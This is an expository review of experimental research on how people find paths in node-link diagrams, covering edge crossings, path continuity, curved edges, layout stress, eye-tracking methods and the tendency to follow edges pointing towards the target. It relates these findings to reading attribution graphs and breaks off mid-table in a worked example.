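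The brain recordings also differed between graphs that a participant found easy and those they found hard. On easy ones, activity was strongest towards the back of the head, in areas involved in vision and spatial judgement. Hard ones also produced activity in the left frontal region, which other studies have linked to working memory. Yoghourdjian and colleagues infer that people judged easy graphs largely by eye, and worked through hard ones step by step while remembering the best path so far. This fits what the task seems to require, but the recordings were noisy, and activity in a broad brain region is only indirect evidence of what someone is thinking.

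Their analysis of the drawings supports this. The number of nodes, edges or crossings in the whole drawing predicted difficulty well, each accounting for about 70% of the variation between graphs. These numbers rise together, so the experiment can't show which matters most. The length and straightness of the shortest path were poor predictors on their own. Yoghourdjian and colleagues think this is because people examined many wrong paths before they answered, so the rest of the drawing mattered more than the path they were looking for. An earlier experiment, on sparser graphs of 42 nodes where 93% of answers were correct, had found the opposite.

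## What makes a path slow to find: measurements from 1995 to 2002

Graph-drawing programs follow layout rules, such as limiting the number of line crossings or making the drawing symmetrical. Until the mid-1990s, these rules were based mostly on the programmers' intuition. Purchase and her colleagues began testing the rules on readers in 1995, and by 1997 Purchase had concluded that crossings do the most harm. In 2002, a study she worked on produced an equation for how many seconds it takes to find a path, with crossings as one of four terms.

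### Crossings in the whole drawing

Purchase, Cohen and James (1995), in *Validating Graph Drawing Aesthetics*, gave 49 computer science students booklets with nine drawings of one graph, which had 16 nodes and 28 edges. Three of the drawings differed in the number of edge crossings (6, 24 or 42), three in how many bends their edges had, and three in symmetry. Students had 45 seconds per drawing to answer three questions. One asked for the length of the shortest path between two nodes. The other two asked for the fewest nodes and the fewest edges they could remove to cut every path between those two nodes.

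Students made more errors when the drawings had more crossings or more bends in the edges. A week later, 35 of them took the test again on a sparser graph, with the same result. Symmetry made no clear difference, but the drawings used to test it had no crossings or bends. Most students answered every question about those drawings correctly, which left little room for symmetry to help. The experiment also did not show whether crossings were worse than bends.

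Purchase designed the 1997 experiment to make that comparison. It used an easy drawing and a hard one for each of five properties: crossings, edge bends, symmetry, the smallest angle between edges at a node, and how closely the drawing followed a square grid. With few crossings, students took an average of 66 seconds to answer all three questions and got 0.29 of them wrong. With many crossings, they took 140 seconds and got 0.80 wrong. The next-worst drawing was the one with many bends, where they took 81 seconds and got 0.53 wrong. Symmetry affected only the time, and neither the angle between edges nor the fit to a grid had a significant effect.

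The evidence that crossings slow people down is solid, but the evidence for the ranking is weaker. The ranking compares a drawing with many crossings to one with many bends, and nobody knows how many bends fairly match a given number of crossings. Purchase noted that her measures of the five properties do not share a scale. The ranking also depends on having many crossings, because the five easy drawings did not differ significantly in errors.

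Ware, Purchase and colleagues (2002), in *Cognitive measurements of graph aesthetics*, also pointed out that rearranging a drawing to add crossings changes other things too, and one of those may be the real cause of the delay. Purchase had kept the other four properties within set limits but had not controlled continuity, which is how straight a path runs through its nodes. Continuity is separate from the bends studied in 1995 and 1997, which were kinks in the middle of an edge. If the paths in the drawing with many crossings were also more crooked, that may account for some of the extra 73 seconds.

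### Measuring the path itself

Ware and colleagues therefore stopped trying to vary one property at a time. They used drawings of 42-node graphs made with a spring layout, which treats edges as springs and nodes as objects that repel each other, and lets them settle into position. In each drawing, 43 students had to find the shortest path between two nodes, which was three, four or five hops long. They answered correctly 93% of the time.

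Because the drawings came out of the layout program with all their properties mixed together, Ware and colleagues separated the effects afterwards. For 137 drawings, they measured the shortest path and compared the measurements with the time people took to find it. They used regression, which finds the weighted sum of the measurements that comes closest to the recorded times. Each weight estimates how much longer people take when one property rises by one unit and the others stay the same. The result was:

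time in seconds = −4.970 + 1.390 × hops + 0.01699 × degrees of turning + 0.654 × crossings + 0.295 × branches

Continuity is measured as the total angle, in degrees, that the path turns at the nodes between its two ends. The turn at each node ranges from 0 degrees if the path runs straight on to nearly 180 if it doubles back. Only crossings on the path count. A branch is an edge that is not part of the path but leaves a node on it, as E–B does for the route A–E–F–G in the infection example.

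Hops alone explained 54.2% of the variance in time. Adding continuity raised this to 64.2%, then adding crossings raised it to 76.0%, and adding branches raised it to 78.4%. Ware and colleagues found that continuity mattered about as much as crossings, though it had not been among the rules designers followed or Purchase tested. By their estimates, one crossing adds as much time as 38 degrees of turning, and a right-angled turn adds slightly more than an extra hop.

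These times are far too long to come from following the line alone. At the speed that Jolicoeur and colleagues measured for single curves, an edge spanning five degrees of the visual field takes an eighth of a second to trace, but the equation adds 1.39 seconds for each hop. Ware and colleagues also measured the physical length of the path, but their final equation does not include it. People probably spend most of the time deciding which edge to take and checking edges that turn out to be wrong.

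### Why only crossings on the path counted

The total number of crossings in a drawing was a poor predictor of how long readers took to find a path in the 2002 experiment. Crossings far from the path make the drawing look messier, but they don't affect a reader who never looks at them, whereas a crossing on the path forces the reader to decide which line continues the one they are following.

This is consistent with the earlier experiments. The most tangled drawing of 1995 had 42 crossings among 28 edges. Each crossing involves two edges, so the average edge had three crossings, and a path of four hops would typically have had about 12. In a drawing that small, adding crossings anywhere adds them to most paths, so the total roughly indicates how many crossings a reader will meet.

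The total number of crossings matters more in dense graphs, where people search much of the drawing. This is probably why it predicted difficulty so well in the study by Yoghourdjian and colleagues. Their study was also less suited to detecting the path's effects, since most of their graphs had several shortest paths and the end nodes were always on opposite sides of the drawing. Even so, adding the number of hops to the total number of crossings raised the explained variation in difficulty from 69% to 83%.

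Kobourov, Pupyrev and Saket (2014) varied the total number of crossings more directly in *Are Crossings Important for Drawing Large Graphs?* They ran layout programs 10,000 times on each graph and kept two drawings, one with the fewest crossings and one with about twice as many. Sixteen people did four tasks on the drawings. On graphs of 40 nodes, the extra crossings raised the average time for a correct answer from 48.8 to 56.6 seconds. On graphs of 120 nodes, the average rose from 58.0 to 62.2 seconds, which Kobourov and colleagues report as not significant.

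This result does not show that crossings stop mattering in large graphs. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a delay of several seconds. The test statistics printed for the large graphs are also inconsistent. A t-value of 2.0 with 16 people corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, but the paper gives 0.24. When Kobourov and colleagues looked at the tasks separately, extra crossings significantly slowed the shortest-path task on large graphs. The other three tasks, such as finding the node with the most edges, don't involve following a path of several hops.

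### Two paths compared

Suppose that one path has four hops, turns by 60 degrees in total, and has one crossing and six branches. Another has five hops, 150 degrees of turning, three crossings and nine branches. The equation gives these times, in seconds:

| Term | First path | Second path |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −4.97 | −4.97 |
| Hops | 4 × 1.390 = 5.56 | 5 × 1.390 = 6.95 |
| Turning | 60 × 0.01699 = 1.02 | 150 × 0.01699 = 2.55 |
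| Crossings | 1 × 0.654 = 0.65 | 3 × 0.654 = 1.96 |
| Branches | 6 × 0.295 = 1.77 | 9 × 0.295 = 2.66 |
| Predicted time | about 4.0 | about 9.1 |

The second path takes more than twice as long to find, although it has only one more hop. That hop accounts for 1.4 of the 5.1 extra seconds. The extra turning adds 1.5 seconds, the crossings 1.3 and the branches 0.9.

A better layout could remove only some of this delay. Moving the nodes can straighten a path and remove crossings from it, but the hops and branches are part of the graph and stay the same in any layout. If the second path were perfectly straight with no crossings, the equation would still predict 4.6 seconds. Straightening one path may also bend others that share its nodes, so a program that isn't told which path the reader wants can't draw every path as well as possible.

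### How far the equation reaches

Because its constant is −4.97, the equation can predict impossible times when used outside the data. For a straight path of three hops with no crossings or branches, it predicts a response time of −0.8 seconds. Ware and colleagues did test paths of three hops, though paths this simple were probably rare in their drawings. One possible explanation is that time rises slowly among easy paths and faster among hard ones. A weighted sum assumes that each extra hop or crossing always adds the same amount of time, so it would then fit the middle of the range but predict times that are too short for the easiest paths.

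The time added by each property is less certain than the total. A longer path has more nodes at which to turn, more edges for other lines to cross, and more places for branches to leave. When properties increase together like this, a regression can predict the total time well but misestimate how much each property contributes. The variance a term explains also depends on the order in which terms enter the regression. Branches added only 2.4 percentage points to the explained variance, but they entered last, after any variance they share with hops had been attributed to hops. In the table, the six branches of the first path add slightly more time than its turning and its crossing combined.

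Ware and colleagues used response times from correct answers only. This is sensible, because a quick wrong answer doesn't show that the correct path was quick to find. But it means their equation doesn't predict the chance of a mistake. A drawing could mislead half its readers into choosing the wrong path and still have a short average time among the rest. There were few errors to study in any case, since 93% of answers were correct.

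Attribution graphs lie far outside the measured range. In a graph with 500 nodes and 10,000 edges, which is modest by the standards Ameisen and colleagues describe, the average node has 40 edges. A path of four hops would pass three intermediate nodes with about 114 branches, and the equation would add 34 seconds for those branches. Nobody has tested whether the time per branch stays constant that far out, and Yoghourdjian and colleagues' participants were already giving up on much sparser graphs. The same properties may still slow readers down, so a circuit reader is likely to take longer on a path that turns sharply at nodes with many edges than on one that runs straight through nodes with few.

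### Curved edges

A path with curved edges can change direction between its nodes as well as at them. Xu, Rooney and colleagues (2012) tested how this affects readers in *A User Study on Curved Edges in Graph Visualization*. They drew the same graphs with straight, slightly curved and heavily curved edges, keeping the nodes in the same positions, and asked 28 volunteers whether a two-hop path joined two orange nodes.

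| Edges | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 5.2 seconds | 84.5% |
| Slightly curved | 6.4 seconds | 82.4% |
| Heavily curved | 7.3 seconds | 67.5% |

Guessing would have given about 50% accuracy, so the heavy curves made the task considerably harder. Crossings could not explain all of the drop in accuracy. Both kinds of curve produced more crossings than straight edges did, but people did worse with heavy curves than with slight ones, even though the heavily curved drawings did not have significantly more crossings. Xu and colleagues proposed by elimination that the length and smoothness of the path mattered more, but they did not measure either property on the paths that people were looking for.

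Their second experiment supports the proposal less well than they suggest. It added Lombardi drawings, which use circular arcs to space the edges evenly around each node and should therefore make paths smoother. Sixty-five new volunteers each saw one type of edge and did four tasks. Averaged over the tasks, people were about as fast with Lombardi drawings (8.7 seconds) as with straight edges (9.2), even though the Lombardi drawings had more crossings. They were slower with slight curves (12.8). But on the two-hop path task, they were least accurate with Lombardi drawings (6.4 correct out of 8) and most accurate with slight curves (7.2). If smoothness were the main influence on finding a path, the Lombardi drawings should have done better.

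*On The Usability of Lombardi Graph Drawings* (Purchase, Hamer and colleagues, 2012) found a more consistent advantage for straight edges. On shortest-path questions, the 69 participants took 11.9 seconds with straight edges and made errors on 8% of trials. With arcs and the nodes left in place, they took 14.8 seconds, and the rise in errors to 12% was not significant. With a full Lombardi layout, which also moved the nodes, they took 13.5 seconds and made errors on 24% of trials. Overall, participants liked the arcs with unmoved nodes most, so their preferences did not reliably predict which drawing they could read best.

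Curving every edge thus seems to make paths slower to find, and heavy curving also causes mistakes. None of these experiments tested edge bundling, which curves edges with similar routes so that they run close together.

### Distances on the page

Many layout programs try to minimise stress, which is the mismatch between distances on the page and distances in the graph. In a drawing with low stress, nodes one hop apart lie close together and nodes five hops apart lie far from each other. Stress is closely related to continuity. If every edge were one unit long and two nodes five hops apart lay five units from each other, the shortest path between them would have to be straight.

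Mooney, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Stress in Graph Drawings*, showed 36 people drawings of graphs with 10, 25 and 50 nodes at nine levels of stress, and asked for the length of the shortest path between two red nodes. Accuracy rose steadily as stress fell. The correlation between the two was 0.97 over all the graphs, and 0.94, 0.87 and 0.80 for the graphs with 10, 25 and 50 nodes. These correlations are so high partly because each is calculated from nine averages, which hide the differences between individual people and drawings.

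The experiment shows that low-stress drawings are easier to read, but not that low stress is the reason. Mooney and colleagues generated the drawings with a program that took only stress into account, and the high-stress ones tended to have more crossings too. Nodes and edges also sometimes overlapped. One set of 25-node drawings was unusually hard for its level of stress, and in eight of its nine drawings an edge on the shortest path lay directly over another edge. Ware and colleagues had found the same kind of confound in the work of the 1990s. No one has yet used regression to separate the effect of stress from the effects of turning, crossings and branches along each path.

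People's answer times, however, were short for low-stress drawings, longest at middling levels, and shorter again at the highest levels, where they more often chose "I am unable to work this out". An equation fitted to these times would make the hardest drawings look fairly easy. Ware and colleagues avoided this problem because their graphs were sparse enough for nearly everyone to finish.

Mooney and colleagues expect the benefit of low stress to fade in graphs of much more than 100 nodes. Attribution graphs are often larger than that, and their usual structure also makes low stress hard to achieve. In a drawing with the model's layers as rows, a single edge from an early feature to the output can run the whole height of the page, while a path of several hops through neighbouring layers covers a small part of it. The distance between two features is then a poor guide to how many steps separate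 them.

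## Recording eye movements over diagrams, from 2004

Answer times don't show what people do while they look for a path. The times that Ware and colleagues measured were far too long for tracing alone, which suggested that readers spend most of their time choosing between edges and checking wrong ones. Researchers can test this by recording where people look. Körner was using this method on hierarchical graphs by 2004, and others have since applied it to many kinds of node-link diagram.

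### From camera images to fixations

Most modern eye trackers film the eye while shining infrared light at it. Software works out the direction of gaze from the pupil and the light's reflection on the cornea, the clear front of the eye. Liu (2015), in *The Evaluation of Information Visualization Techniques Using Eye Tracking*, a doctoral thesis at Arizona State University, explains that analysts divide the recording into fixations and saccades. A fixation is a pause on one spot, usually for 100 to 600 milliseconds, and a saccade is the jump to the next. People take in most visual information during fixations. The whole sequence is called a scanpath.

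The number of fixations counted in a recording depends partly on how the analyst defines a fixation. In *Reading Strategies for Graph Visualizations that Wrap Around in Torus Topology*, Chen, Ngo and colleagues (2023) counted one whenever the gaze stayed for at least 80 milliseconds in a region whose width and height added up to no more than 130 pixels.

To summarise the data, analysts often mark areas of interest, such as a circle around each node, and measure how long people looked at each. They can also make a heatmap, which colours each part of the diagram by how much people looked at it. Because a heatmap doesn't show the order in which people looked, two people can look at the same places in entirely different orders and produce identical maps, as Lopez-Cardona, Duraisamy and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comparative Study of Scanpath Models in Graph-Based Visualization*.

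A drawn scanpath keeps the order of fixations, but it uses circles for fixations and lines for saccades, so on top of a node-link diagram it looks like a second graph. *GazeGraphVis* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) raises this problem. It also criticises gaze videos, which replay the screen with a moving cursor at the point of gaze, because they take a long time to watch and analysts can easily miss fast eye movements. Huang recorded videos of this kind for *An Eye Tracking Study into the Effects of Graph Layout* (2008).

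### Why edges are harder than nodes

A node is compact and often has some space around it, so a fixation close to a node is probably on it. It is harder to tell which edge a reader is looking at, because edges are long and thin and cross each other, and a reader may look at only a few points along one. People also see sharply across about two degrees of the visual field, which is about 2 centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away, and several lines can fit in that space.

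Yang and colleagues therefore widened their areas of interest. They counted a gaze point as on a node or edge if it was within 60 pixels (about two degrees) of it. If an edge lies on the line Ax + By + C = 0 and the gaze point is (x, y), the distance from the point to the line is |Ax + By + C| / √(A² + B²). The line extends past the edge, so the software also has to check that the gaze point lies between the edge's two ends.

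With areas this wide, the same gaze point often counts for several edges. Suppose two edges leave a node 30 degrees apart, and someone looks exactly along one of them. At a distance r from the node, the gaze is r × sin 30°, or half of r, from the other edge, so it counts as being on both edges for the first 120 pixels. In one of the graphs that Yang and colleagues analysed, the average edge was only 189 pixels long.

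Calibration adds another error. Before a recording, participants look at a series of known points so that the software can map images of their eyes to screen positions. Okoe, Alam and Jianu (2014), in *A Gaze-enabled Graph Visualization to Improve Graph Reading Tasks*, accepted a calibration if the recorded positions were within half a centimetre of the true ones. On the screen used in *Low-Cost Eye-Trackers* (2015), which had four pixels per millimetre, that would be 20 pixels. In the 2015 paper's recordings, some fixations scattered around the point where the person was supposed to be looking, while others clustered tightly in the wrong place. Scatter tends to average out over many fixations, but a constant offset does not. If two parallel edges are half a centimetre apart, an offset of that size could put every fixation on the wrong edge without any sign of the error in the data.

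Okoe and colleagues reduced the offset by comparing the arrangement of the last three fixations with that of nearby nodes. When 12 participants had to select nodes by looking at them, the correction improved their results by about 25%. It relies on nodes having separate, known positions. The software could not distinguish edges that ran side by side, but it did well with a long edge that crossed a dense region at a different angle from its neighbours. Any tracker will leave some ambiguity about which object a person is looking at. *Uncertainty-Aware Scarf Plots* (2025) proposes a gaze timeline that shows this ambiguity instead of assigning every fixation to a single object.

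### Finding the nodes, then the relation

Körner counted fixations in different phases of each task to show that people first find the two nodes and then reason about how they are related. Körner considers this an efficient way to read, presumably because readers who find both nodes first don't waste effort on irrelevant edges.

Fixation counts alone are weak evidence for such stages, since people might think about the relation while still looking for the second node. The follow-up experiments in *Eye Movements Indicate the Temporal Organisation of Information Processing in Graph Comprehension* are more convincing. The experimenters used people's eye movements to decide when to mask or change the graph, which let them test whether any reasoning had happened by then.

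Koch, Kurzhals and colleagues (2022), in *Visualization Psychology for Eye Tracking Evaluation*, use Körner's model to explain Huang's finding that readers first try edges pointing towards the target. If people have not worked out the route during the search, an edge's direction is one of the few cues they have. But Körner's graphs were hierarchies, and in a folder hierarchy only one route connects two folders, so the model doesn't explain how people choose between several routes.

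Liu measured the stages in more general graphs. The experimenter read out the numbers of two nodes, and participants then had to find the nodes and the shortest path between them. Forty-three people took part, and 30 of them provided the gaze data. The average times were:

| Nodes in graph | To look at one end node | To look at the other | To finish the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds more | 3.0 seconds more |
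| 10 | 1.4 seconds | 1.9 seconds more | 10.6 seconds more |
| 20 | 2.4 seconds | 3.7 seconds more | 22.5 seconds more |

As the graphs grew from 5 nodes to 20, the time to find both end nodes about tripled, and the time for the rest of the task grew more than sevenfold. The figure of 22.5 seconds is probably too high, because the whole task averaged 22.7 seconds by stopwatch on these graphs. Even so, finding the path took much longer than finding its ends. Liu used the scanpaths to divide the search for the path into exploring the graph, comparing possible paths and confirming the answer.

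### Comparing layouts

In *Comparing the Readability of Graph Layouts using Eyetracking and Task-oriented Analysis*, Pohl, Schmitt and Diehl (2009) tested 36 students on random graphs of 10, 15 and 20 nodes. They drew each graph in three layouts. The force-directed layout used attraction and repulsion, like the spring layout in Ware and colleagues' study. The orthogonal layout used only horizontal and vertical lines with right-angled bends, and the hierarchical layout placed the nodes in rows. One task was to name the nodes along any path between two given nodes.

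| Layout | Correct answers | Path given was the shortest |
|---|---|---|
| Force-directed | 93% | 68% |
| Orthogonal | 91% | 2% |
| Hierarchical | 58% | 40% |

In the heatmaps for the force-directed and orthogonal layouts, almost all the fixations were on nodes. In the hierarchical layout, many were on crossings, and Pohl and colleagues concluded that following its edges took more effort. They also noticed that people seemed to ignore long edges in the orthogonal layout, which could explain why people so rarely gave the shortest path. These explanations are plausible but unproven. Each heatmap combined all the participants, so it cannot show whether the people who looked at crossings made the mistakes.

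When people only had to find a node by its label, they all succeeded, in under three seconds on average. Their search patterns did not depend on the layout, which agrees with Körner's finding that a graph's properties hardly affect the search stage.

The hierarchical layout did poorly on random graphs, which have no natural rows. This result may not apply to attribution graphs, which researchers usually draw with the model's layers as rows. Pohl and colleagues expected the layout to work better for following flows in a graph with a clear hierarchy, but they did not test this.

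Liu compared force-directed layouts with circular ones, which place all nodes on one circle, and concentric ones, which place them on several rings. On path tasks with 20 nodes, people answered correctly 72% of the time with force-directed layouts, 59% with circular ones and 56% with concentric ones. Surprisingly, people did better overall when 40% of the possible edges were present than when only 20% were, but this was because of one drawing. In the sparser concentric graph, an overlap made most people see a connection that did not exist, and only 20% answered correctly. In the other two layouts, people did slightly better on the sparser graph. Liu used one drawing for each combination of layout, size and density, so a chance feature of one drawing could look like a general effect.

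Comparing the gaze of people who were right and wrong about the same drawing is more informative. In one force-directed graph, an edge seemed to connect to a node that it only passed. Among people who avoided this mistake, 7% of gaze shifts between nodes went from that node to the one where the edge really ended, compared with 3% among people who made it. The people who answered correctly had apparently checked the doubtful connection.

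Liu then tested the same people on real diagrams of research collaborations, some with more than 100 nodes. With force-directed layouts, everyone could tell in about five seconds whether two researchers had collaborated. With concentric layouts, people had to name someone who could introduce one researcher to another. On this task, 71% succeeded with the small diagram and 31% with the large one. Liu counts these results in favour of force-directed layouts, but the comparison isn't fair because the second question was harder.

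### Later experiments and tools

Chen and colleagues studied diagrams that wrap around the screen, so that an edge leaving the right side continues from the left side. Wrapping gives the layout program more freedom to reduce clutter, but readers have to find where each cut edge resumes. Some versions repeated part or all of the diagram around its borders so that people could follow an edge into the next copy. Thirteen of the 19 recordings were complete enough to use.

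In the version without repeats, people made significantly more long glances back and forth than with partial repeats, and they also moved more often between separate clusters of fixations. Chen and colleagues conclude that this extra looking explains why people had performed poorly with that version. This explanation is reasonable, but they chose their measures after seeing patterns in the same recordings, which makes chance differences more likely to appear significant.

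Yang and colleagues built their software to examine gaze over a whole graph and at single nodes and edges. It draws scanpaths in three dimensions, with time as the third, so that repeated visits to a node don't overlap. They used it to study ten computer science students looking for shortest paths in graphs of 25 nodes and 50 edges. The students searched from left to right in 84% of trials when the end nodes were side by side, and from top to bottom just as often when one was above the other. They normally read in these directions too.

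Other results from this study are less secure. People searched sparse regions before dense ones in 49% of trials, which Yang and colleagues consider noteworthy, but they would do so about half the time by chance. People also seemed to look longest at long edges that pointed roughly towards the target, but a long edge has a larger area of interest, so it collects more gaze points even if nobody is interested in it.

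Okoe and colleagues used gaze to change the diagram while people read it. Their software faded edges that passed through the centre of view but ended far away, and highlighted nodes and edges the person had recently looked at. The network had about 900 nodes and 2,500 edges, so it was closer in size to an attribution graph than most graphs used in laboratory studies are. The software made people about 30% more accurate at judging, from a three-second view, whether two nodes were directly connected. It did not significantly help them find paths of three or four hops. One reason may be that whole regions lit up where nodes had many connections, which would probably happen in attribution graphs too.

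Recording gaze is expensive, so Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tested whether AI models could predict it instead. They recorded 40 people answering questions about criminal records drawn as graphs of three or six nodes, then compared their scanpaths with those the models predicted. One model scored best on hard questions about the larger graphs by three of the four similarity measures, and on easy questions about the smaller graphs by the fourth. The experiment used small graphs and questions such as how many people were in jail, so it is a poor guide to whether these models could predict gaze during a long path search.

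### Looking, noticing and concluding

People often think about what they are looking at, and researchers who use gaze to study reasoning usually assume that they do. But people can also attend to things out of the corner of their eye. In the curve-tracing experiment by Jolicoeur and colleagues, participants could trace a line after a glimpse too short for eye movements to help much. In the experiment by Pohl and colleagues, students looked almost only at nodes in the force-directed drawings, though they must have followed edges. A reader may therefore have considered an edge even if the tracker recorded no fixation on it.

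Liu had the same problem with the end nodes. Some people answered before the tracker had recorded them looking at both nodes. Either the tracker missed a fixation or the person saw a node without looking straight at it. Liu left these cases out of the timings.

Gaze is direct evidence of attention but not an unambiguous record of thought, according to *From Scores to Strategies* (2026). Looking at something does not guarantee a correct conclusion. In one of Liu's dense graphs, some participants searching for the node with the most edges looked at it and compared it with others, but still had trouble telling which had more. A long fixation may mean that something is difficult or interesting, and in the experiment by Yang and colleagues it sometimes meant that people were waiting for the mouse cursor to catch up with their eyes.

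Asking people to think aloud can reveal why they rejected a path, which eye trackers don't record. But Koch and colleagues warn that thinking aloud may disturb both reasoning and natural eye movements. They describe an alternative in which people work in silence, then comment on a replay of their own gaze. This leaves the task undisturbed, though people may forget their reasons or invent better ones afterwards. Circuit readers may spend an hour or more on one graph, so replaying a few selected moments would be more practical than replaying everything.

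Dawson and colleagues had people trace their searches with a pen. A pen stroke is easier to match to an edge than a fixation is, and it records wrong turns. But a hand moves more slowly than an eye, so tracing may change how people search, and it doesn't capture edges they rejected at a glance.

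## Why readers first try the edges that point at the target

When several edges leave a node, readers tend to start with the one that points most directly at the target. Weidong Huang noticed this while studying why edge crossings slow readers down. He called it the geodesic-path tendency, because a geodesic is the shortest line between two points, which on a flat page is a straight line. This is a reasonable way to search many drawings, but in some it leads readers to a longer path, and they stop searching before they find a shorter one.

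### A delay that the crossings did not cause

*Establishing Aesthetics based on Human Graph Reading Behavior* (Huang, 2011) describes two eye-tracking experiments. In the first, Huang analysed the eye movements of 12 postgraduates as they looked for short paths in small social networks, such as the business ties among families in Florence. The largest network had 11 nodes and 15 edges. Huang drew five pairs of diagrams by hand. Each pair showed the same network with the same two nodes highlighted, but only one of the diagrams had crossings on the shortest path.

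People took 9.36 seconds on average with the crossings and 7.78 seconds without them. This difference alone doesn't show that the crossings slowed people down, because the drawings with crossings also had more branches leading towards the target. In the gaze videos, people's eyes passed smoothly over the crossings, and the extra eye movements were mostly on edges that were not part of the path. Huang concluded that people had followed the branches towards the target and then had to come back. One reader described trying the edge closest to the end node first and sometimes reaching a dead end.

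In one pair of drawings, people were 0.87 seconds faster when the shortest path had eight crossings than when it had none. Most of them started from whichever highlighted node was nearer the top or left. In the drawing without crossings, that node had four edges to try. In the drawing with crossings, the opposite end of the path was at the top left, and its only edge led to a neighbour of the target.

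This was weak evidence for a general habit, because only one of the five pairs showed a significant difference by itself and Huang arrived at the explanation after watching the videos. Huang also thought the crossings might have done unusually little harm because the networks were tiny and most of the edges crossed at nearly right angles. The second experiment, with 16 people, used larger graphs and tested crossing angles and branch direction separately.

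### Crossing angles

The graph for testing angles had 32 nodes and 43 edges, in two unconnected parts. The only path between the two end nodes was six hops long and lay in one part. Huang drew that part the same way every time and rearranged the other part around it to change the crossings. This kept the path's length and turns constant, which avoids the problem that Ware and colleagues had found in earlier work on crossings.

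| Crossings on the path | Average time to find the path |
|---|---|
| None | 6.81 seconds |
| At nearly right angles | 14.74 seconds |
| At sharp angles | 29.41 seconds |

All the differences were significant, and nobody gave a wrong answer. With crossings at nearly right angles, people's eyes moved more slowly but still smoothly. At sharp crossings, their eyes went back and forth around the crossing point, which Huang took as a sign that people were unsure which line to follow.

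Research on curve tracing suggests why. Lines that cross at a sharp angle stay close together for longer. Five millimetres from a right-angled crossing, the other line is five millimetres away, but if the lines cross at 10 degrees, it is less than one millimetre away. If people trace with a window that can contain only one line, as Jolicoeur and colleagues proposed, they have to shrink the window well before a sharp crossing and keep it small until well after it.

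The angle may not account for the whole difference between the last two rows, because the drawing with sharp crossings also had more crossings, as *An Eye Tracking Study into the Effects of Graph Layout* acknowledges. *Developing aesthetics for graph drawing based on eye tracking* (Huang, 2015) reports that in a later controlled experiment, which tested the angle more directly, crossings at 70 degrees or more were equivalent to no crossings.

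That is hard to reconcile with the table, where crossings at nearly right angles doubled the time. Huang had suggested earlier that the small delay from each wide crossing adds up on longer paths. This explanation is plausible, since the path in the table had six hops and those in the first experiment had at most three, but it is untested. The equation from Ware and colleagues adds the same 0.65 seconds for every crossing, which may be an average of short delays at wide crossings and long delays at sharp ones.

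### A near route and a far one

To test the effect of direction, Huang drew a graph of 20 nodes and 32 edges in three ways, labelled f1, f2 and f3. The shortest path between the two end nodes had three hops in each drawing. In f1 it ran far from the straight line between those nodes and had no crossings. In f2 and f3 it ran near the line and had three crossings, all at nearly right angles.

Drawing f1 also had a route of four hops that lay closer to the straight line. When Huang highlighted the end nodes, 15 of the 16 people searched this route first. Most of those who found the shorter path did so late in the search or just before they answered, and some never found it. When people had to locate the end nodes themselves, 12 of the 16 searched the four-hop route first. Perhaps they knew less exactly where the target was, though a difference of three people may be due to chance.

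The errors were less predictable:

| Drawing | Shortest path | Wrong answers, ends highlighted | Wrong answers, ends not highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | Far from the line | 3 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| f2 | Near the line | 5 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| f3 | Near the line | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |

People probably made these errors because they found a longer route in f1 or f2 and took it for the shortest. Slips in counting or clicking are a less likely explanation, since the same people made no mistakes on 96 questions about the six-hop path, which had no competing routes.

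But f2 should have been easier than f1, because its shortest path ran near the straight line. The result surprised Huang, who went back to the videos. People had spent most of their time on the left of the drawing, where more edges crossed. Most had been late to find the correct path, which consisted of a few long edges through a sparse region. Six people said long edges had influenced them, and one said a path of a few long steps is harder to see when it runs outside many short ones.

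So a path can lie near the line and still not be found early. The tendency affects which edge people try next, and other edges may point towards the target almost as well. In f2, promising short edges on the crowded side of the drawing seem to have kept people busy. This explanation is incomplete, because the shortest path in f3 also had three hops and three crossings, yet nobody got f3 wrong when the ends were highlighted. The earlier write-up, which swaps the labels f2 and f3, reports that long edges in a sparse region had been expected to stand out, and leaves the puzzle for later research.

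Chance may be part of the answer. If five people each make a mistake on one of two equally hard drawings, all five mistakes will fall on the same drawing one time in 16. The second task also produced the most errors on f2, but it used the same people and the same drawing, so it adds little independent evidence.

Speed can be misleading. With the ends highlighted, people answered fastest on f2, where almost a third of their answers were wrong. They took 13.3 seconds on f2, 13.6 on f1 and 16.1 on f3, though the differences weren't significant.

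### The controlled experiments of 2009

*A graph reading behavior* (Huang and Eades, 2009) called the earlier eye-tracking evidence subjective because it depended on somebody watching a video and judging which path a person was following. Huang and Eades therefore ran two controlled experiments, one to establish that the tendency exists and one to measure its effect on performance.

In the first, two separate paths joined the highlighted nodes, and people followed the one closer to the straight line 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. The habit is strong, but people often depart from it. If they chose the best-aligned edge 75% of the time at every node, independently of their earlier choices, they would choose it at three nodes in a row only 42% of the time, so two people with the same habit could soon be searching different parts of a drawing.

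People might also prefer the path closer to the straight line because such paths tend to be shorter on the page. The second experiment is less open to this objection. It used graphs with dead-end branches and drew each graph twice, once with the dead ends leading towards the target and once with them leading away. People were significantly faster and made significantly fewer errors when the dead ends led away. Huang's summary doesn't give the size of the improvement, so a designer can't tell from it how much time a better layout would save.

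Still, this is the strongest evidence that the tendency matters. Both drawings showed the same graph, so they had the same number of hops and branches. The equation from Ware and colleagues adds 0.295 seconds for each branch on the path, regardless of its direction. The 2009 result implies this figure is too low for a branch that points at the target and too high for one that points away.

Other researchers have since found the same habit. Yang and colleagues saw it in 75.5% of searches, more often than any of the other four habits they counted. Dawson and colleagues found that an average of 60% of people began with the edge best aligned with the target, though fewer did so when even that edge was almost at a right angle to the target. Both results are good evidence that the habit is real, but the percentages aren't comparable, because the first describes a whole search and the second only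 its first step.

### The tendency as a procedure

Someone who followed the tendency strictly would search like this:

1. At the current node, compare the direction of each untried edge with the direction of the target.
2. Follow the edge with the smallest angle between the two.
3. Repeat at the next node until the path reaches the target or a dead end.
4. To look for another path, go back to a node with untried edges and take the one with the next smallest angle.

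The infection example from the beginning, in which A–E–F–G is one hop shorter than A–B–C–D–G, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose G is 10 centimetres to the right of A. B, C and D are one centimetre above the line from A to G, at 3, 5 and 8 centimetres to the right of A. E and F are four centimetres below the line, at 2 and 8 centimetres, and no edges cross.

| At node | Edge to | Angle from the direction of G |
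|---|---|---|
| A | B | 18° |
| A | E | 63° |
| B | C | 8° |
| B | E | 93° |

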